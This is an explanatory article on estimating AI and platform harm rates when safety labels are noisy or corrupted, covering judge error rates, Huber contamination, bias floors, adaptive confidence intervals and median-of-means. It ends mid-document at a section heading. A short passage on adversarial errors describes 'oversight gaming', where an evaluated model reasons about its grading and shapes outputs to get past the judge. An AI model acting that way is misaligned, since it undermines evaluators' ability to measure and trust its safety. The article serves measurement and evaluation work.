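# Estimating harm rates from noisy or adversarially corrupted safety labels

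## What is a harm rate, and how do labels distort it?

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that are harmful. Developers publish harm rates when they release a model, and outside testers use them to compare models. Online platforms publish a similar figure, the share of views that go to content breaking their rules. All of these figures are calculated from labels. A person, or a model used in place of one (a *judge*), reads each output in a sample and marks it harmful or harmless, and the reported rate is the share marked harmful. Both make mistakes, so the rate can be wrong even when the sample is large and fairly drawn. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with screening tests. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when part of the data is bad, offers another approach.

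In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that the measured rate of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to improvements that quarter in the training and workflows of its human reviewers, which changed how they labelled the sample. What users saw may therefore not have changed, even though the measured rate rose by about half. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta similarly attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training of its labellers.

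A later figure is harder to interpret. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta reported that nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had also announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. The amount of nudity and the way Meta measured it may both have changed in the same months, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed to the fall.

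### What the rate refers to

The harm rate θ (theta) is the *estimand*, the quantity to be estimated. It is the probability that an output drawn from a stated distribution of prompts and responses is truly harmful. If any part of that definition is left unspecified, two honest testers can publish very different harm rates for the same model.

A measured harm rate depends most on the prompts used. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model's violation rate is 0.00 on harmful chat requests and 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that act as agents. Neither number is the model's general harm rate. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports error rates on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that these rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also uses a method called Deployment Simulation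 to approximate ordinary traffic. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. The resulting estimate applies to something close to real use, at least as long as users keep asking for similar things.

The definition of a harm rate should also specify the product's configuration. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), 94.67% of responses were harmless. With claude.ai's system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The harm rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same model.

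A harm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic scores single-turn tests by prompt, but it scores longer tests by conversation, and a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. On child safety, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 passed 99.90% of single prompts and 84% of conversations. The gap is partly due to harder material, since a simulated user steers the conversation towards harm, and partly due to the number of responses in each conversation. If each response had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 9.6% of ten-response conversations would contain at least one harmful response.

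Platforms usually count views. Google, in its *Transparency Report*, estimates the share of YouTube views that go to rule-breaking videos by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, weight each item by the number of times users saw it:

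θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Here Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. A violating post counts toward this rate in proportion to its views, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing.

With yes-or-no labels, a mildly rude reply also counts as much as a working weapon recipe. A *severity-weighted* harm rate is instead the average of scores for how bad each output is. Suppose 10,000 responses include 100 harmful ones, 99 with a severity of 1 and one with a severity of 1,000. The average severity is about 0.11, but it would be about 0.01 without that one response. With yes-or-no labels, one response among 10,000 can change the rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. From here on, "harm rate" alone means the yes-or-no version.

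The word "truly" in the definition depends on a standard for what counts as harm. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that no universally valid definition of harm exists. They point out that AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, includes questions about drug-related acts that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. When a platform changes its rules, θ itself changes. In its list of *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, Google notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025. That rise was not a labelling error, since a labelling error is a departure from the rules in force at the time.

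To find such departures, testers need *trusted labels*, a small set of careful human or expert labels that they treat as the truth for calibration or audit. Pinterest checks its judge, a large language model, against a reference set labeled by its policy specialists. Dobi and colleagues write that when the judge wrongly flags an item, the specialists usually find it borderline and rarely plainly innocent. They still count the flag as an error because the metric has to follow the written policy. By contrast, Anthropic's grading, which it describes as "deliberately conservative", flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A reader with a narrower definition of harm would call some of that 5.33% false alarms.

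### Sampling error and label error

Suppose a tester collects 10,000 responses, the true harm rate θ is 1%, and exactly 100 of the responses are harmful. With perfect labels, the tester divides 100 by 10,000 and gets 1%. The share of responses labeled harmful is an *estimator* of θ, meaning a rule for guessing θ from data.

Another 10,000 responses might contain 93 harmful ones, or 108, and the guess would move accordingly. *Variance* measures how widely the guesses scatter across repeated samples. Its square root is the *standard error*, which for a share with perfect labels is

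√(θ(1 − θ)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. A common approximation is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, here 0.8% to 1.2%. Small tests give much wider ranges. Beyer and colleagues work out the case of 75 successful attacks in 150 prompts, where the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and they note that common test sets for such attacks hold only 100 to 500 prompts.

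*Bias* is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many repeated samples. This estimator has no bias when the labels are perfect and the sampling is fair, but an imperfect judge introduces it.

The judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% labels the 10,000 responses.

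| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All responses | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The tester now publishes a harm rate of 1.89%, almost twice the truth, and more than half of the flags are false. In general,

expected share of flags = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

The ten missed harms lower the figure by 0.10 percentage points and the 99 false alarms raise it by 0.99, for a bias of 0.89 points. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields more flags than all the real harm does. Dobi and colleagues note that at a true rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags false, whereas missed harms can lower the figure by at most the share of harms that the judge misses. They therefore tune Pinterest's judge mainly to avoid false alarms, while requiring a minimum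 TPR.

The distortion depends on the true rate. For the judge in the example, the overestimate shrinks as harm becomes more common, reaches zero at a true rate of about 9.1%, and becomes an underestimate above that. A model with a true rate of 20% would get a measured rate of 18.8%. Labels also distort comparisons. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 2.78% to 1.89%, a drop of about a third. The change in the measured rate equals the change in the true rate multiplied by TPR − FPR, known as *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags provide no information about harm. Here it is 0.89, so a change of one percentage point in the true rate changes the measured rate by 0.89 points.

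Collecting more responses does not fix any of these problems. The table shows results for the same judge at increasing sample sizes, with the true rate fixed at 1%. A tester who treated the judge's labels as correct would expect to compute these intervals.

| Responses | Standard error of the flagged share (points) | Typical 95% interval | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.05% to 2.73% | 0.89 |
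| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1.62% to 2.16% | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 1.81% to 1.97% | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.86% to 1.92% | 0.89 |

Collecting a hundred times as many responses cuts the standard error to a tenth but doesn't change the bias. The interval narrows around 1.89%, so a tester with a million responses is more confident than one with a thousand but no closer to the true rate. Statisticians often combine bias and variance into the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. At 10,000 responses, the squared bias already makes up about 98% of the mean squared error.

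Pinterest's experience is consistent with this arithmetic. The company typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily movements in the metric come more from labelling decisions and shifts in topic than from sampling error. They write that where labelling is the weak point, a larger sample alone does not make the metric more convincing, so they work on the judge's instructions and add human checks.

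Measuring very rare harms requires the most accurate judges. OpenAI regenerated replies to roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and used a judge built on its GPT-5 Thinking model to grade them in 19 categories. One event in this sample corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. If the true rate is about 0.003%, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one event. These figures account only for sampling error, but a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about ten false events to the roughly three real ones expected at a 0.003% rate.

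A tester who knew the TPR and FPR exactly could correct the distortion with simple algebra. Usually the tester knows them only roughly, but can still calculate the *worst-case error*, the largest error possible under the stated assumptions. Suppose the tester trusts the TPR of 90% but knows only that the FPR is between 0 and 2%. If the true harm rate is 1%, the expected share of flags could be anywhere from 0.90% to 2.88%. Ignoring sampling error, the worst-case error from using that share as the harm rate is therefore 1.88 percentage points. A worst-case error is only as believable as the assumptions behind it, and those depend on why the labels are wrong.

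### Four kinds of label error

*Random errors* occur at rates that depend only on whether the output is harmful. The judge in the example has the same 10% chance of missing each harmful response, regardless of its source. Pinterest's basic error model also assumes one TPR and one FPR for all items under a policy. Under that assumption, a mistaken flag on a borderline image is one draw from a stable error rate.

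*Heavy-tailed scores* can make an estimate unstable because a few outputs carry far more weight than the rest. On Pinterest, for example, most items get few views and some get a great many. If the judge mislabels one of the most-viewed items in a day's sample, that mistake can swing the whole day's estimate, particularly when the true rate is very low. Severity scores have the same problem, and a correct label on an extreme item can shift the average just as much as a wrong one.

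*Differential errors* occur at rates that depend on which model produced the output. Anthropic ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, on several of its models. Each model also served as the judge that had to confirm its own successful attacks used the intended flaw. The judge's TPR and FPR may therefore differ from one tested model to the next, so a difference between two scores can reflect the attacks, the judging, or both.

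*Adversarial errors* arise when someone or something with a stake in the label acts to influence it, such as an annotator paid to pass bad outputs or the evaluated model itself. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the evaluation result. These errors need not occur at a stable rate, and they fall where they distort the estimate most. A judge that performed well on earlier trusted labels may therefore fail on outputs that a model has shaped to get past it.

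## How far can a small share of corrupted data move a mean?

An ordinary average offers no protection against bad data. If a tester averages 10,000 severity scores and someone changes one to 1,000,000, the average rises by about 100. The *median*, the middle value when the scores are in order, barely moves. Robust statistics is the study of how best to estimate a quantity when the tester knows the maximum share of bad data but not its pattern. Even the best estimator has a *bias floor*, an error that more data can't remove. Its size depends on the share of bad data and on how extreme the clean data can be. Most of this theory concerns numerical scores such as severity ratings, and yes-or-no labels behave differently.

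### Who corrupts the data, and what do they know?

The standard model of bad data comes from a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, reprinted as Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. Each observation comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution Q with probability ε:

observed distribution = (1 − ε)P + εQ

The number ε (epsilon) is the *contamination fraction*, and Q can be any distribution. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model. Huber's estimators are compromises between the mean and the median.

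In this model, the corrupting party may know P and can choose Q, but it does not choose which observations are corrupted and never sees the sample. A software fault that sends a random 1% of responses to a broken judge would fit this model, provided the judge's scores don't depend on the responses. A sample of 10,000 would then contain 100 bad scores on average.

Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, arrange the stronger models in order. Their motivating examples are poll respondents who hide their opinions and constituencies that report rigged results. The first change to Huber's model caps the number of bad observations at εn, where n is the sample size, but gives the corrupting party no more knowledge than before. This resembles a tester who sends exactly 100 randomly chosen responses to a contractor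 and gets worthless scores back. The change matters little in practice. Bateni and Dalalyan show that the worst-case error under Huber's model is at most the worst-case error under the capped model with 2ε in place of ε, plus e^(−nε/3) times the width of the range of possible answers. With 10,000 observations and ε = 1%, the exponential factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

An *oblivious* adversary decides in advance which observations to corrupt and what values to replace them with. It may know the clean distribution and can coordinate the corrupted values, but it cannot see the clean sample. For example, annotators are oblivious if they agree before starting work to give everything in their queue a low score.

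All of these parties replace observations regardless of their original values. A judge with a blind spot is different, because its errors depend on the response it is scoring, though not on the rest of the sample. For instance, it may score one rare kind of harmful response as zero. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a suitable model, in which the adversary can remove good data as well as add bad data, as long as the overall distribution changes by no more than ε. This model is strictly stronger than Huber's.

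In the strongest model, *adversarial contamination*, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and then replaces up to εn of its n observations. The closest real case is an insider who can edit the finished file of scores just before the company calculates its average. With ε = 1% and 10,000 scores, this person can set the 100 worst to zero.

A tester who can collect enough extra data can cancel the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare an adversary who sees the sample with one who can make the same kinds of edits but must commit to them beforehand. They prove that any method that copes with the second can also cope with the first, if the tester collects a polynomially larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. They infer that keeping a dataset private does not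 add much robustness. However, the theorem requires impractically large samples. Even if the adversary can only switch yes-or-no labels, protecting a method that uses n records takes on the order of n⁴, so a method that needs 100 records would require roughly 100 million. Estimating a single mean doesn't require this subsampling, because the best estimators have the same error floor, up to a constant factor, under Huber's model and the adversarial one.

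### Why part of the error never goes away

Statisticians measure the difficulty of an estimation problem by its *minimax risk*. The tester picks an estimator, and the worst clean distribution and worst contamination for that estimator determine its risk. The minimax risk is the lowest value that any estimator can achieve:

minimax risk = min over estimators μ̂ of [ max over P and Q of E|μ̂ − μ(P)| ]

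Here μ(P) is the mean of the clean distribution P, μ̂ is the estimate, and E is the average over repeated samples. P must come from a stated class, such as all distributions with a standard deviation of at most σ. Without such a restriction the risk is infinite, because a tiny share of the clean data could lie arbitrarily far out.

In Huber's model, the number of bad observations is random, so there is a tiny chance that they make up more than half the sample, in which case the error has no limit. Bateni and Dalalyan show that this makes the expected error infinite for every estimator when the possible means are unbounded. Most results instead give a limit on the error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for example 95%.

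The bias floor exists because two different clean distributions can produce identical data after contamination. The amount of contamination this takes depends on their *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. If the distance is 0.01, the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions.

1. Take two clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and a total variation distance of ε/(1 − ε), which is slightly more than ε.
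2. Draw both density curves and trace whichever is higher at each point. The area under the traced curve is 1 plus the total variation distance, or 1/(1 − ε). Multiplying the curve by 1 − ε brings the area back to 1, so the result is a proper distribution. Call it Y.
3. Subtract (1 − ε)P₁ from Y. What remains has a total probability of exactly ε and lies where P₂ is higher than P₁. If the corrupting party uses this remainder, scaled up, as its Q, then contaminated data from P₁ follow Y.
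4. Do the same with P₂. Contaminated data from P₂ also follow Y.
5. The tester sees data from Y in both cases, so any estimator behaves identically in both. Every possible answer is at least half of |μ₁ − μ₂| away from one of the two means.

More data lets the tester estimate Y more precisely, but Y is the same whether the truth is P₁ or P₂. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data with a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 1%, corruption can produce the same Y from two distributions whose means differ by about 0.025. No estimator can therefore guarantee an error below about 0.013.

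Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, turn the argument into a general rule. It uses a quantity from earlier work by Donoho and Liu, the *modulus of continuity*:

ω(ε) = max { |μ₁ − μ₂| : TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) }

The quantity ω(ε) is the largest gap between two means that contamination at level ε can hide. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is at least of the order of ω(ε) or the best error possible with clean data, whichever is larger. The same rule holds for other quantities, such as a variance, with the error in that quantity replacing |μ₁ − μ₂|. To find the lower bound for a new problem, one looks for the two most different values whose distributions are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other.

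### How the floor depends on extreme values

Suppose 99% of the scores in a dataset are 0 and 1% are 10. If all the scores are honest, the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. If the 10s are all contamination, the true mean is 0. Huber's model with ε = 1% allows both cases. An estimate of 0.05 is off by 0.05 in either case, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

More generally, let a clean distribution put probability ε on the value σ/√ε and the rest on 0. Its mean is ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, and its variance is σ²(1 − ε), which is close to σ² when ε is small. A corrupting party can imitate this distribution when the clean values are all 0, so the floor for distributions with finite variance is at least of the order of σ√ε. It is no higher than that order because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a part of a distribution with probability ε can move the mean by at most σ√ε.

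An adversary can hide real extremes as well as invent false ones. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, consider an adversary who lowers the largest scores, roughly the top ε/2 of the distribution, to a common cut-off. The result looks exactly like an honest sample from a distribution that never goes above the cut-off. They show that, for a single mean, either this change or leaving the data alone does almost as much damage as any strategy can. Hidden extremes are the greater worry for a safety tester, because a false score of 1,000 prompts someone to look at the response, but a severe response with a score of zero does not stand out.

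In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, a single response with a severity of 1,000 brought the mean to about 0.11, and the standard deviation was about 10. At ε = 1%, the floor for a standard deviation of that order is about 1, or nine times the measured mean. An insider could have caused an error of this size by changing 100 scores from 100 to zero. The tester would see exactly these data, but the mean before the edits would have been 1.11.

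Stronger assumptions about the clean scores lower the floor. A *sub-Gaussian* distribution produces extreme values no more often than a bell curve does. A distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite may still have a finite *moment of order 1 + r*, meaning that the average of |X − μ|^(1+r) is finite for some r between 0 and 1. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) lists the best possible floors for these classes.

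| Assumption about the clean scores | Distance at which a share ε can lie | Best possible floor | At ε = 0.1% | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | fixed by the known shape | σε | 0.001σ | 0.01σ |
| Sub-Gaussian | σ√log(1/ε) | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.003σ | 0.02σ |
| Finite variance | σ/√ε | σ√ε | 0.03σ | 0.1σ |
| Finite moment of order 1 + r only | s/ε^(1/(1+r)) | s·ε^(r/(1+r)) | 0.1s (r = ½) | 0.2s (r = ½) |

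In the last row, s replaces the standard deviation as the measure of spread and equals the moment raised to the power 1/(1 + r). Logarithms are natural, and all entries omit constant factors.

In the last three rows, the floor is ε times the distance in the second column, because a share ε of the data can move the mean only by ε times how far out it can plausibly lie. The floor is lower in the Gaussian case because the tester knows the exact shape of the curve. Too many points far from the centre would not fit that shape, so the adversary can hide only a small shift. If the tester assumes only finite variance, cutting the floor to a tenth takes a hundredfold reduction in contamination, whereas with Gaussian data a tenfold reduction is enough.

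The two-distribution argument implies that the extra factor √log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data remains under Huber's weaker model if the class includes every sub-Gaussian distribution. Lugosi and Mendelson suggest that it might disappear. Moving a share ε of a bell curve out to a distance of about √log(1/ε) leaves it sub-Gaussian, and Huber contamination of the original curve can produce the same distribution.

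Known estimators reach each of these floors up to a constant. The median reaches the floor for Gaussian data. For sub-Gaussian and finite-variance data, Lugosi and Mendelson use a version of the *trimmed mean*. Half of the data sets a low and a high cut-off. In the other half, any score beyond a cut-off is moved back to that cut-off, and the scores are then averaged. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that median-of-means reaches the floor in the last two rows.

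The constants can be large, however. With finite variance and ε = 1%, the example of 0s and 10s shows only that the worst-case error is at least 0.05σ. Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantee for their trimmed mean is 10σ√(8ε) in large samples, or about 2.8σ. That is more than fifty times the lower limit, and too weak to be much use in reporting a harm score. De Juan and Mazuelas say that work in this area aims to find the right rate for the error, not to make the constants small. The table is therefore a good guide to how the floor changes with ε and with the tails, but a tester cannot use it to set an error bar.

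### When more data stops helping

Bounds on the error of robust estimators usually have two parts, an ordinary sampling error and a term for the bad data. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls the second the "cost of contamination". For distributions with finite variance, the best achievable error with probability 1 − δ is of the order of

σ ( √(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε ).

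The two terms are equal when n = log(2/δ)/ε. At 95% confidence, that is about 370 observations for ε = 1% and about 3,700 for ε = 0.1%. Beyond this point, more data can at most halve the bound.

The floor is lower for data with lighter tails, so it is worth collecting more data. If we again ignore the constants, the sampling error at ε = 1% falls to the floor at about 8,000 observations for sub-Gaussian data and about 37,000 for Gaussian data. For Gaussian data at ε = 0.1%, this takes 3.7 million observations.

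In the finite-variance case, the adversary controls only about four observations at the crossover, since εn = log(2/δ) ≈ 3.7. Fewer bad points than this do not change the order of the error, because a heavy-tailed sample can produce a similar error by chance if it contains a few too many or too few extreme values. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) makes this comparison precise. The best possible error rates for heavy-tailed and adversarial data become the same when one substitutes log(1/δ)/n for ε.

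Chen and colleagues (2017) ask how much contamination a sample can contain before the error rate gets worse than with clean data. For the mean of Gaussian data, the limit is about √n bad observations, again up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, that is 100 in a sample of 10,000 (1%) and 1,000 in a sample of a million (0.1%). A tester who pays for a larger sample to get a more precise estimate therefore also needs cleaner scores, or much of the money is wasted.

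### What if nobody knows ε?

All of these bounds depend on ε, which cannot be determined from the scores alone. In the dataset of 0s and 10s, for example, no test on the scores could distinguish an ε of zero from an ε of 1%. Contamination that follows the clean distribution exactly is undetectable, but it also does not change the distribution's mean.

A tester can produce an estimate without knowing ε exactly. Calculating a median doesn't require ε at all, and the median's error will be small if ε is small. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) gives a more general method that works like a tournament between candidate distributions. For each pair of candidates, it finds the event on which they disagree most and favours the one whose predicted probability for that event is closer to the event's share in the data. The candidate with the most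 wins becomes the estimate, and the procedure doesn't use ε. The trimmed mean of Lugosi and Mendelson needs only an upper limit on ε, but its guarantee then depends on that limit rather than on the true share.

Confidence intervals are much harder, because the tester has to say how large the error might be. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study Gaussian scores with a known standard deviation of 1. When ε is known, they give a 95% interval that runs in each direction from the median by

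√(2.1π) × (1.36/√n + ε) ≈ 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε),

as long as 1/√n + ε is small. When the tester knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible length of an *adaptive* interval, one that does not use the true ε but gets shorter when the data are cleaner, is of the order of

1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

The first term remains even when the data contain no contamination, so a tester with clean scores who cannot rule out 5% contamination still has to report a wide interval. Halving 1/√log n requires raising the sample size to its fourth power, for instance from 10,000 to 10¹⁶.

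The reason is again that different true values can produce similar data. Suppose that a clean sample comes from a bell curve centred at 0. It could look like a contaminated sample from a curve centred slightly to one side if the contamination made up the difference between the two curves. Contamination can do that everywhere except far out in one tail, where the second curve is already too high and adding data can't lower it. A sample of n observations reaches only about √(2 log n) standard deviations from the centre, so it rarely contains the points that would distinguish the two cases.

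Luo and Gao's adaptive interval uses the tails of the observed scores to bound the mean. Contamination of up to 5% can add many points to the lower tail but remove only a small part of the clean data there. The observed lower tail therefore cannot start much higher than the clean distribution would put it, which gives a lower limit for the mean. The upper tail gives an upper limit in the same way. The procedure repeats the calculation at many distances from the centre and keeps the tightest limits.

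The following table compares the two formulas on clean Gaussian data. Each entry is half the width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations.

| Observations | Tester knows ε = 0 | Tester allows for ε = 1% | Tester allows for ε = 5% | Adaptive interval, ε at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.16 | about 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0035 | 0.029 | 0.13 | about 0.45 |

The adaptive interval is far wider than the one in the column before it, which puts the 5% limit into the median formula. Both are valid for any ε up to 5%. With these formulas, the adaptive interval becomes the shorter of the two only after more than 10⁴⁰ observations. Luo and Gao call fixed-width intervals like the one from the median formula unappealing because their length does not shrink with cleaner data or a larger sample, and in the long run they are right. At any sample size a tester could collect,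 though, it is better to find a defensible upper limit for ε and use that.

Evidence for an upper limit on ε, the share of corrupted records, has to come from outside the scores. If a tester rechecks 300 randomly chosen records against trusted labels and finds none corrupted, ε is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if nobody can alter the records after the recheck.

How much longer a confidence interval must be when ε is unknown depends heavily on the problem. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) considers an adversary who can shift the true values behind some of the observations but cannot change the random measurement noise. The paper finds that adaptive intervals are then only polynomially longer than intervals that use ε, instead of exponentially longer. If the tester does not know the noise level either, no adaptive interval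 can be shorter than the order of σn^(−1/8), about 0.3σ at 10,000 observations.

Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, estimate how strongly an outcome depends on other measured variables when an unknown share ε of the noise in the outcome is corrupt. Their intervals are as short, up to a constant factor, as they would be if ε were known. Corrupt noise that is unrelated to the measured variables can shift the general level of the outcome, but it cannot easily imitate a dependence on one of them. A tester might therefore be able to say how severity changes with conversation length while remaining unsure of its average level. For a yes-or-no proportion, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, work out exactly how much not knowing ε lengthens the interval, an amount that depends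 on the proportion itself.

Estimating several means together is harder. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the Gaussian result to d means at once, such as the average severity score in each of 19 categories of harm. The smallest possible joint confidence region has a size of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε), but constructing it takes too long when d is large. They also give evidence that this difficulty is inherent. Within a broad class of algorithms, shrinking the region to a size of 1/√m requires a number of observations or computing steps that grows roughly like d raised to a multiple of m. When ε is known, fast methods give regions of the best possible order.

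## What does median-of-means guarantee for heavy-tailed losses?

Median-of-means splits the losses (scores where higher means worse) into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme loss can distort its own block's average but barely moves the median, so the method suits heavy-tailed data, where a few extreme values dominate. On clean data it estimates the mean with very high confidence, and with enough blocks it also withstands corrupted scores. Its weakness for safety work is that a real catastrophe may barely change the estimate either.

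### Where heavy tails come from

A severity scale that tracks damage has a heavy tail, because the worst outputs can do thousands of times more damage than typical harmful ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, the one response with a severity of 1,000 accounted for 91% of the total severity and nearly all of the variance. A scale from 1 to 5 would avoid the heavy tail, but it would rate the worst outputs as only five times as bad as the mildest harmful ones.

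Weighting by views has the same effect. Suppose 9,999 sampled posts have 100 views each and one has a million. That post accounts for half of the views, so if the others are harmless, its label alone determines whether the measured rate is 0% or 50%. Sampling views instead of posts, as Google does on YouTube, avoids the problem.

The method testers use to measure very rare outputs can also produce heavy tails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study how often a model gives a harmful answer when given the same request repeatedly. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and counted an answer as harmful if a judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely next word at every step, 1.6% of requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly drawn answers per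 request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Judge errors could explain part of this rise. A request counts if the judge flags even one of its 10,000 answers, so a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors can distort their estimates.

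Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so they use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to undo the alteration:

estimated probability of harm = (1/n) Σ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if the judge flags answer xᵢ and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the altered model's. An answer that the altered model gives 50 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/50. Apart from judge errors, the estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every answer that the original can.

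With 1,000 weighted answers per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that weighting reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The comparison provides little evidence about much rarer harms, because 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to measure them. In smaller tests of flattery and invented facts, with 20 questions for each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

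The weights are heavy-tailed when the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original produces more often. Suppose the original gives such an answer with probability 10⁻⁴ and the altered model with probability 10⁻⁶, so the answer's weight is 100. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model will almost always contain no such answer, and the estimate will be too low. In about one sample in 2,000, the answer will appear and raise the estimate to 0.2, which is 2,000 times the true rate.

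Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the altered model close to the original. For example, they can have the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it, so that the weight depends only on the opening. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests, and those settings gave the smallest errors in their tests. But their final estimate is an ordinary weighted average, so a single huge weight can still distort it.

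They also found that the probability of harm depends heavily on how a request is worded. For the model Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised it from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If a share F of requests falls below some danger threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts were accurate, but the split was random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests, and new topics could be harder to forecast.

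### The method and a small example

Suppose a tester has 15 severity scores, shuffles them and deals them into five blocks.

| Block | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 900 | 301 |
| 5 | 4, 0, 2 | 2 |

The ordinary mean is 61.8. The sorted block averages are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 301, so median-of-means gives 2. If the score of 900 had been 3, both methods would have given 2. Three of the five blocks would need to contain huge scores to make the median huge.

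A different shuffle can give a different answer, so the tester should fix the shuffle before seeing the scores. Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, removes this dependence for a smoothed variant of median-of-means by using every possible block of a given size instead of one set of non-overlapping blocks. The error bound keeps the same form, but large samples have too many possible blocks for an exact calculation to be practical.

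### Why it works on clean data

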